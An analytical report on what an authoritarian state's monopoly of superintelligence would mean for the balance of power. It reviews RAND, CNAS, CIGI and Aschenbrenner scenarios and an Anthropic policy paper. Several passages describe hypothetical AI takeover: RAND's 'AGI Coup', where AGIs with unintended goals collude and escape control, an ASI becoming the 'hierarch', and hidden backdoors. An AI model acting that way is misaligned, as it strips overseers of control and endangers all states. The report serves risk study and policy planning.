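# Superintelligence in the hands of an authoritarian state: effects on the global balance of power, and the comparison with AI proliferation

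## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it or knows whether anyone will. Writers in security studies, philosophy and AI policy increasingly ask what would happen to other countries if an authoritarian state had it, and most of them have China in mind. An authoritarian state here means one whose rulers cannot lose office in a free election and answer to no independent court or press.

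The question is what a government that its citizens cannot vote out could do to other states if it had AI systems that outperform the best human teams at scientific research, military planning, hacking and weapons design. It could run as many copies of these systems as its data centres can hold. It might be able to dictate terms to every other state. It might only grow richer and better armed, as great powers have done before, and still face rivals that it dares not attack. Or the AI systems might not obey the government.

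The question compares one state's monopoly of superintelligence (sole control, with no rival near it) with the spread of the technology to others. Spread is an obvious remedy for monopoly, but it would also give more governments, and perhaps criminal groups and lone individuals, whatever weapons superintelligence makes possible. Someone arguing against monopoly can easily end up arguing for spread without noticing, and vice versa.

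### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A single system that could draft contracts, debug payroll programs, plan chemistry experiments and do many other tasks to a professional's standard would qualify. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. An example would be a system that did in a month what a national weapons laboratory does in ten years. Definitions vary. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, uses "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Some experts quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori,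 Behrens and colleagues, 2025) expect it to outthink all of humanity combined.

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could then design a better one.

A hypothetical example shows why strategists care about a lead (the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's). Suppose country A reaches the point of self-improvement six months before country B, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point, A has done five years' worth of research at the old pace. A six-month lead would have meant little in steel or shipbuilding, but here it amounts to a generation of technology. The calculation assumes that B cannot steal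 A's results, that A has enough compute (the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI) to keep up the pace, and that research would speed up about tenfold. People dispute all three assumptions.

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and political strength among states. New technology can shift it, but the direction depends on who else has the technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the machine gun as an example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). It helped the attacker when only one army had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

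A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means enough superiority for complete world domination. The United States did not have this from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power but still could not give orders to the Soviet Union. A state would come closer if it could disable its rivals' launch systems by cyberattack and shoot down nearly every missile they still managed to fire, because their nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to.

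Proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many states, groups or individuals. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine might also help a small group design a pathogen. If its developer releases it as an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and nobody can recall it. Ordinary models already spread this way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. These models are not superintelligent, and using one is not in itself dangerous, so the finding is much better evidence of how fast AI spreads than of the harm that results.

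Third Way's *What Is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* concludes from the arrival of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to the best American ones, that an intelligence explosion and proliferation might happen together. That would remove the worry about a monopoly but leave many others. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, applies the comparison to military power, considering whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

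### Building it, controlling it, using it

"Who will win the AI race?" combines three questions: who builds superintelligence first, who controls it, and who can use it to gain power over others. These may not all be the same party.

AI builders today are mostly private firms. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A government may therefore have had little to do with making a model developed in its territory, and may not be able to dictate how the model is used. In late 2025 and early 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while its model, Claude, was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal sees little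 doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, even though the interests of Chinese firms and the state do not always overlap.

Control of the system can also change hands after it is built. A rival may steal the model, and an engineer or an intruder may hide a backdoor in it. Amadori and colleagues describe possible "snap coups", in which whoever commands the system overturns the political order of the country that built it. A democracy that builds superintelligence first could therefore stop being a democracy, which complicates any comparison that assumes the holder's form of government stays the same.

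Speaking of a state "controlling" ASI also assumes that ASI does what its owner wants. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the central assumption behind predictions that the first state to build ASI will dominate the world, and a substantial group of researchers rejects it. Rendall and colleagues describe the alternative in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top, but an ASI that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", in which case it would hardly matter which state had built it.

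Even if an AI system is obedient, a state still has to find good uses for it. Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, because it led the world in battleships, saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz describes AI as an enabling technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, so its effects depend heavily on how armies and economies use it. Jacob Stokes makes the same point about AGI in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives,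 and the conversion might sometimes fail.

How far these points about AGI apply to ASI is uncertain. An AI better than any general staff at planning might also be better at working out how it should be used. But a plan still needs factories, soldiers and officials to carry it out.

### How the question reached heads of government

Bostrom wrote in 2014 about "projects", which could be firms, laboratories or governments. He argued that whether one project gained a decisive strategic advantage depended largely on how fast AI improved. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, one project would probably have no close rival. If that took decades, rivals would keep pace and no project would gain such an advantage.

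In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Horowitz opened his 2018 article with that remark but discussed only narrow AI, systems that do one constrained task, because experts disagreed about whether anything more general was near or centuries away. He described two possible futures. If civilian firms drive the technology and military uses stay close to civilian ones, the technology spreads quickly and being first brings little advantage. If the important uses come out of secret defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, countries that are already powerful become more so. The later debate over superintelligence repeats much of this argument with higher stakes.

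The question entered official American policy advice in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, held six public hearings that year, heard 59 witnesses and approved its report unanimously. The first key recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission asked for multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which gives a project's orders priority with suppliers. Both measures concern the pace and scale of development, not control of the resulting system.

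The Commission also defined AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to what this report calls superintelligence. Readers who took the Commission's recommendation to be about a capable office assistant therefore misunderstood it.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The rivalry continued, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devoted a chapter to China's bid to control the "AI stack", the whole chain from chips to finished models. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* reports that it came out days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to the same article,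 the Commission judged that Xi's military purges had concentrated the power to make war more than at any time since Mao. If so, a superintelligence controlled by China might in practice be controlled by one man.

### Four positions

The main answers fit in a sentence each.

- Democracies must get there first, because superintelligence will give its first holder decisive power and an authoritarian holder would use that power for conquest abroad and total control at home.
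- No state would gain decisive power, because turning AI into strength is slow and costly and rivals can copy, adapt and resist.
- Racing is the greatest danger, because states that hurry for fear of each other raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI itself, whoever is ahead.
- No state may be allowed to get there alone, so the others should stand ready to stop any solo attempt, by sabotage if need be or by an agreement that binds everyone.

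*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), is a clear example of the democracies-first view. Aschenbrenner expects a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", but even he says that the worst risks come in a tight race.

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' public statements into three doctrines rather than four positions. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of ASI and dies out or never recovers its place. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work, but states and the order among them remain recognisable.

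The democracies-first view is the dominance doctrine with a preference about who should dominate. People who doubt that any state would gain decisive power broadly fit the replacement doctrine. Opponents of racing draw heavily on the extinction doctrine. People who want to stop every solo attempt to build superintelligence can draw on the dominance doctrine, if they fear that the winner will rule the world, or the extinction doctrine, if they fear that it will lose control of the AI.

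Some people's views fit more than one doctrine. The survey cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three: for saying that a temporary lead could become a durable one, for putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent (deliberate misuse included), and for an essay on the economic and medical benefits of AI. The survey is not a poll, so it can't be used to estimate how many experts hold each view.

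### What can count as evidence

No authoritarian state has acquired superintelligence, so nobody can measure how it would affect the balance of power. According to a CNAS commentary (2025), "no one knows whether AGI is possible", and Stokes calls his method "informed speculation". There are still arguments for and against each position, but they are speculative.

Much of the writing on this question is argument. World domination through AI requires three things to be true together: automated research gives the leader a gap that no one can close, the gap yields weapons that no one can counter, and the operators keep control throughout. Such a scenario can be unlikely overall even if each step seems likely. Someone who thinks each step is 70 per cent likely, given the steps before it, should put the chance of all three at only about one in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). These figures are invented,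 and one in three would still be a high probability for an outcome of this kind.

Much of the rest is historical analogy, and the conclusions depend heavily on which analogy is chosen. Horowitz likens AI to electricity, a technology with many uses that may spread quickly, so much depends on how well each country adopts it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Formal models are more explicit because their builders write down assumptions, such as how much faster research goes once AI does it, and calculate what follows, but the results can be no better than those assumptions.

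Expert surveys record opinions, which change over time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 specialists gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the respondents thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster in the five years after that. Estimates of when AGI will arrive have since become much earlier. Observations of present systems, such as counts of chips and downloads, are more reliable, but they are mostly evidence about AI that falls well short of ASI.

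It is easier to find out what people in government believe, and their beliefs matter even when they are false. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the pressure for an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This expectation also affected the advice participants gave in a series of exercises run by the research institute RAND and set on the day after AGI appears. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who believed that AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures.

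## What scenario studies say about who gains power

RAND's exercises are one kind of scenario study, in which researchers describe several possible futures in detail and assess what each would mean for governments. These studies are the most systematic attempts so far to work out who would gain power from AGI. But researchers choose futures that are important or instructive, and many are unlikely. The studies can therefore show what an outcome would depend on without showing how probable it is.

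### How researchers build scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) found little theory in the academic literature, so they also read public statements by companies, technologists and journalists. They drafted a few scenarios and discussed them in 26 confidential interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They then reworked the drafts into the eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, which RAND published in July 2025.

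The team assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so the scenarios are not evidence that it would. It also picked futures for the size of their effects, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. American adversaries come out ahead in two of the eight scenarios because the team sorted its futures into a grid with two boxes for that outcome, so the proportion is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is. The interviewers asked which future people thought most likely, but the published summary gives only the themes of the answers and no count. Most interviewees were AI experts, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may therefore lean towards technical matters.

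Scenarios are more useful for testing plans. In RAND's assumption-based planning, the planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on and then chooses signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption failing. For example, if the American government planned to stay ahead by leaving AI to private companies, it would be assuming that AGI will be profitable. If it isn't, companies may be unable to raise money for further development, and Pavel and colleagues conclude that the government would then have to invest much more itself. Officials can watch for falling investment without estimating how likely it is.

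### RAND's eight futures

One axis of the grid is how centralised AGI development is, from a single actor or small coalition to many actors. High costs favour centralisation because few can afford the chips, data centres and electricity. Cheaper training methods, stolen models and open releases have the opposite effect. The team chose this axis partly because governments can influence it, for instance through export controls on chips. The other axis is the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or development stops.

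| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains power | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies | Allies adopt AGI quickly and together keep chips from rivals |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China | China, which draws level | AGI is so costly that only large firms and states can build it |
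| The Wild Frontier | Many states, firms and groups | Non-state actors, at the expense of states | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, slowed by a treaty | Nobody | An accident frightens governments early enough |
| The New '90s | The United States | The United States | Rivals cannot close a lead of more than a year |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads | China | AGI suits authoritarian government better than democracy |
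| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AI systems | AGIs with unintended goals cooperate and escape control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States leads | Nobody | China finds the American lead intolerable and takes drastic action |

In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China each try to deny the other the means to build AGI, but both fail and end up with roughly equivalent systems. Each puts AI into drones, submarines and cyber weapons and tries to lock other countries into using its own AGI. Tension over Taiwan and the South China Sea makes a miscalculation more dangerous, and the two governments trust each other too little to coordinate on safety. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for American adversaries, although China does not come to dominate anyone. The United States loses its clear military and economic edge and ends up at parity with China.

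The New '90s scenario is named after the decade following the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. In it, AI is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them, so the American government decides that wide access is too dangerous and takes direct control of development. Other countries reach each level of AGI more than a year later and fall years behind in using it. This may be because export controls denied them compute, tight security stopped them from stealing the models, or they failed to find another technical route. American AGIs speed up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the gains compound. Pavel and colleagues admit that historical analogies for this scenario are weaker than for the others, but they offer the American position after 1945 and after the Cold War, and Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution.

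The balance between attack and defence accounts for much of the difference between The New '90s and the scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads. In the coalition scenario, defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, so governments can let firms and the public use it widely, which makes society harder to attack. If attack has the advantage, those same governments have a reason to keep AGI to themselves. Software security could therefore determine whether the United States leads an alliance or holds something close to a monopoly.

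In the Corked Bottle scenario, a large AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens their data centres to international monitoring, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened nuclear sites to inspectors. The United States and China both sign, and both cheat. Because inspection is patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of a violation, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or unexplained economic growth. RAND classifies this scenario as "halted", although development continues slowly and in secret. The treaty keeps AGI away from non-state groups, but only because AGI remains expensive. The rivalry between the two powers is unchanged, and either could abandon the treaty at any time.

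In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China gains the most power by leading in the commercial and social use of AGI. It offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and replaces its low-skilled workers with industrial robots. The United States is busy with disinformation, unemployment and unrest at home. It turns to protectionism, which slows its growth and strains its alliances, and its influence abroad shrinks. China gains a great deal of influence, but it does not disable other countries' nuclear weapons or dictate terms to the world, so its gain falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

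The scenario depends on the assumption that AGI would fix traditional weaknesses of authoritarian government, such as poor planning and the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell the ruler what he wants to hear. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI advisers could solve the dilemma because they would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". On planning, they recall that many Western intellectuals once feared that the Soviet planned economy would outperform markets, a fear that had proved unfounded by 1991. Their evidence that AGI might change this comes from Chinese surveillance and urban-planning systems. These systems are far less capable than AGI, so they are better evidence that AGI could improve authoritarian planning than of how much it could improve it.

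### Four phases on the way to AGI

Most of RAND's scenarios describe a settled outcome, while Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS describes four successive phases. The United States and China are both pursuing AGI in the first, one of them is about to achieve it in the second, only one has it in the third, and both have it in the fourth. A monopoly on AGI may therefore be temporary, though nothing guarantees that the country left behind will catch up.

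Stokes expects the choices and risks to change from phase to phase, and several of his recommendations suit one phase best. While both countries are still trying to build AGI, Washington has to decide how much to stake on it and how much on AI that will be useful sooner. Stokes advises it to balance the two, keep American money and technology from helping China, and build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems.

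When one country is close to AGI, the other has to decide whether to stop it. Stokes proposes an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme, so that officials consider the decision before they face it. He does not recommend an attack. In case China gets AGI first anyway, he advises preparing to catch up by reverse engineering the technology or stealing it. That advice assumes that the United States would still have time and freedom to act, but it might have neither if AGI gave China a decisive strategic advantage.

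When the United States and China both have AGI, much of their competition is likely to be for influence in other countries. Stokes wants the United States to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without needlessly restricting their choices. He also recommends discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels, because he thinks the two countries will need to compete and coordinate at the same time.

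Governments might disagree about which of these phases they are in if AGI arrives gradually or in a laboratory that outsiders cannot observe. This uncertainty matters most at the cusp. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to AGI may attack needlessly, while one that waits for proof may find that the rival already has it. Beijing would face the same problem if American companies were ahead.

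### A single holder of superintelligence

RAND and CNAS write mainly about AGI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, went further in a one-day workshop it held in Ottawa with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in March 2025. The participants, about 30 in all, included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. CIGI's report on the workshop, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), describes five possible situations in 2030.

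The five scenarios are based on three variables: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. In the mildest scenario, progress stalls at roughly the present level. In "Precarious Precipice", AI becomes much more capable without reaching AGI, and people gradually hand over so many decisions to it that society becomes fragile. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence. Two or more controllable superintelligences produce "Hypercompetition", with very fast economic growth and a danger of war fought at machine speed. A single controllable one produces "Hyperpower", with the same growth and a danger of global tyranny. In the last scenario, superintelligence cannot be controlled and threatens humanity's existence, whoever built it.

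In Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota attribute the risk of tyranny to a "single unconstrained actor", which could be a country, a political or military faction within it, or a chief executive and his allies. Participants therefore suggested checks inside companies and national governments as well as between countries. A democracy would need these checks too, given the risk of a snap coup.

Some participants also recommended banning the development of AGI and ASI until a legitimate process, informed by scientists and citizens, had found the risk tolerable. Canada can't impose this on the United States or China. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the scenarios, want other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. They think AGI and ASI could be as little as one or two years away, and they consider a stall unlikely at current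 rates of progress. The workshop did not test these judgements.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, has a longer list of ways transformative AI might be misused and, unlike RAND, gives its scenarios rough ratings. It rates war brought on by all-or-nothing competition over AGI as "high" in severity and "moderate" in plausibility. In another scenario, "expansionist stable totalitarianism", followers of an ideology gain a large lead in AI and impose their values on others. The ratings are only the group's opinions, but it is helpful to have them stated openly.

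At the other extreme, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a scenario in which AI capabilities remain uneven. Companies sell agents that can browse websites and use software, but fully general agents progress slowly, struggle with long-term planning and get sidetracked online. Their output still includes basic errors, such as the claim that bowling balls float. Sole control of such systems would have commercial value but would hardly let a state rule its rivals. CFG describes its scenarios as "not predictive", and this one is mainly useful as a reminder that the power a state gains from an AI monopoly depends on what the AI can do.

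### Tabletop exercises

RAND runs tabletop exercises to study how people would react to a crisis, which written scenarios can't show. Participants play officials facing an invented crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs across nine AGI scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per session. The exercises imitate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior American officials who advise the president. RAND says one participant plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion, while the others work out what the crisis means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a response.

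Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, is the exercise closest to an AGI race. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. Before judging the politics, players therefore had to assess two technical claims, that China's timetable was realistic and that the American company had AGI.

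Players who worried mainly about falling behind China recommended slowing its progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. To speed up American work, players often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Belief in a first-mover advantage generally made players more aggressive and affected how seriously they considered steps that might destabilise relations with China.

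The players could not settle how large or lasting that advantage would be. They argued about what would go wrong for the United States if China crossed the threshold first, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage. Two Moonshots therefore cannot show who would gain power. The players also represented only the American side, and China's decision was written into the scenario, so the exercise reveals little about how Beijing would respond to the moves they recommended.

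Players in exercises about other dangers had different priorities. In four runs of the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. The proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and watching for biological outbreaks. A government that prepared only for a Chinese breakthrough might neglect these measures.

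### What decides the winner

How hard AGI is to copy matters in nearly every study. If AGI is cheap, RAND's Wild Frontier scenario follows, and states lose ground to companies, criminals and radicals. If it is expensive, the contest narrows to the United States and China. RAND's axis of centralisation combines the cost of building AGI with the ease of catching up, but even an expensive technology may be easy and cheap to copy once someone has shown that it works. Pavel and colleagues concede that being a "fast follower" might bring most of the benefits, unless the follower lacks compute. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the ease of imitation among the main disagreements about AI's future, along with whether superintelligence is coming and whether China is determined to win at the frontier.

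The second variable is how a country uses AGI once it has it. China wins in Authoritarian Advantage because it adopts the technology more smoothly than the United States, and the democracies win in RAND's coalition scenario for the same reason. Neither winner has to invent AGI first. This fits Stokes's argument that states have to convert AGI into power, and it suggests that the number of months between American and Chinese models could leave out much of what determines who gains power.

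Control of the AI matters most when the AI is most capable. In the CIGI scenarios, a loss of control turns a contest between states into a threat to all of them. RAND's AGI Coup ends similarly. Companies rush AGIs into chip design, software and military work and use them to speed up AI research, which produces clearly superhuman systems. These systems coordinate until society cannot function without them. A few firms dominate the market at first, but they lose out along with everyone else. Pavel and colleagues cite early research in which language models colluded, but say they assume collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has observed.

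None of RAND's eight scenarios ends with a single company controlling both its AGI and its government. Companies gain some power in the Wild Frontier scenario, but they share it with many others. CIGI's warning about a chief executive and his allies comes closer to the single-company outcome. RAND's failure to include that outcome is a serious omission, given how much of today's AI private companies control.

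The scenario studies mostly do not cover the case of an authoritarian state with sole control of superintelligence. In Authoritarian Advantage, the leading state is authoritarian, but it has AGI rather than superintelligence and gains influence through trade and surveillance technology. In Hyperpower, one holder controls a superintelligence, but the scenario's defining variables do not include the holder's form of government. The closest match is the totalitarian entry on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list.

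RAND's grid also separates two dangers that could easily occur together. In the authoritarian scenario, the ruler's AGI advisers are loyal and truthful, while in The AGI Coup the systems pursue their own goals. A dictator could have AGI that pursues its own goals while believing it was loyal, and a government that punishes bad news might be slow to discover the mistake.

Countries other than the United States and China hardly appear as winners or losers in these scenarios. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth possible outcome, in which both powers gain at the expense of the rest of the world, but they include it in the first two because they expect one side to gain more. India or Brazil might be equally dependent on someone else's AGI in Cold War 2 and The New '90s, even though the two scenarios look like opposites from Washington.

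## The case that democracies must get there first

People who want democracies to reach superintelligence first think that the holder's form of government could decide whether political freedom survives. They include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. They disagree about how final a victory would be, but their arguments share four premises:

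1. Superintelligence will give its first holder a decisive strategic advantage, or at least a large and growing one.
2. Someone will build it soon, even if a particular country holds back.
3. An authoritarian state that had it would probably use it to conquer other countries or to make repression permanent.
4. A long enough democratic lead would prevent this and also buy time to make the technology safe.

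They conclude that democracies should build it first, and by a wide margin.

The argument needs all four premises. If nobody were about to build superintelligence, democracies could hold back without fearing that a dictatorship would overtake them. If an authoritarian holder would behave much like a democratic one, it would matter far less who won. The fourth premise is difficult because the speed a country needs to keep its lead conflicts with the slower pace needed to make its AI safe. The argument also assumes that the winning country would remain democratic and use its power with restraint.

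### Aschenbrenner's version

Situational Awareness starts its argument with an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI systems can do AI research, they might go from roughly human level to far above it within months. The leading country would then have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working day and night.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems working on weapons to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years, nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft a couple of years after that. Robots would take over manufacturing, so the leading country would also outproduce its rivals. He considers economic growth of tens of per cent a year plausible. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would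 be almost fourteen times as large after a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power.

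The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a conventional battle, but it is much weaker evidence about world domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the coalition's aim was to drive it out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war also doesn't show that a lead of one or two years in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons. Aschenbrenner reaches that conclusion by assuming that research will speed up enormously.

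He is less certain of the third premise than his tone suggests. He says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. He wants political systems that can discover and correct their mistakes because he doesn't know which values are right, so his case doesn't rest on the superiority of Western values. He fears that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police could make a mistake permanent.

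### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to use part of its lead to make AI safe. It might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it can control its systems, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safer. A country 24 months ahead could pause for six months and still lead by 18, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not pause. He therefore thinks a long lead is safer than a short one, as well as more likely to bring victory.

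He sees little hope in a treaty signed while the race is still close. If a few months could decide everything, either side would gain enormously from a secret crash programme. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating.

He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power. He also hopes the offer would dissuade rivals from a last-ditch attack.

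The deal is weak because China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could overwhelm it, and Aschenbrenner proposes no way to enforce the promise. The timing is also difficult, because a rival that saw defeat coming might attack before the United States was sure enough of winning to make the offer.

The plan also assumes that the United States can keep its lead. If Chinese spies stole the trained model, a two-year lead could disappear immediately, and a less cautious government might then get through the intelligence explosion faster. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were easy to infiltrate, so his first request was for much tighter security.

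### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents a more moderate version of the case. The company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028. It describes two hypothetical worlds to illustrate the effects of policy, but does not say how likely either is.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world's economy runs on American systems. Democracies use these systems to secure their computer networks, and they have time to set rules for the technology. The lead gives Washington bargaining power over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

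In the second world, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers have broken into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across much of the developing world, which gives Beijing influence there.

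China has no monopoly in either scenario. The paper's introduction mentions that China could overtake America, but the second scenario describes near-parity. This is far milder than the conquest Aschenbrenner fears, and someone who worried about any monopoly, American or Chinese, might prefer it to the first scenario. Anthropic objects to near-parity partly because it would strengthen China and partly because it would discourage caution. Companies with a rival just behind them would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments might be reluctant to regulate.

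Anthropic divides the competition into four "fronts": the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. It considers intelligence the most important but thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It says little about resilience, although a democracy with mass unemployment and a divided public might find it hard to use a lead well.

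Anthropic also objects to the word "race", which can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects an ongoing contest, so its version of the first premise is weaker than Aschenbrenner's. But it also argues that an early advantage grows. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can increasingly help build their successors. Even without a finish line, one side could fall too far behind to realistically catch up, and Anthropic's talk of "locking in" a lead suggests it has something like this in mind.

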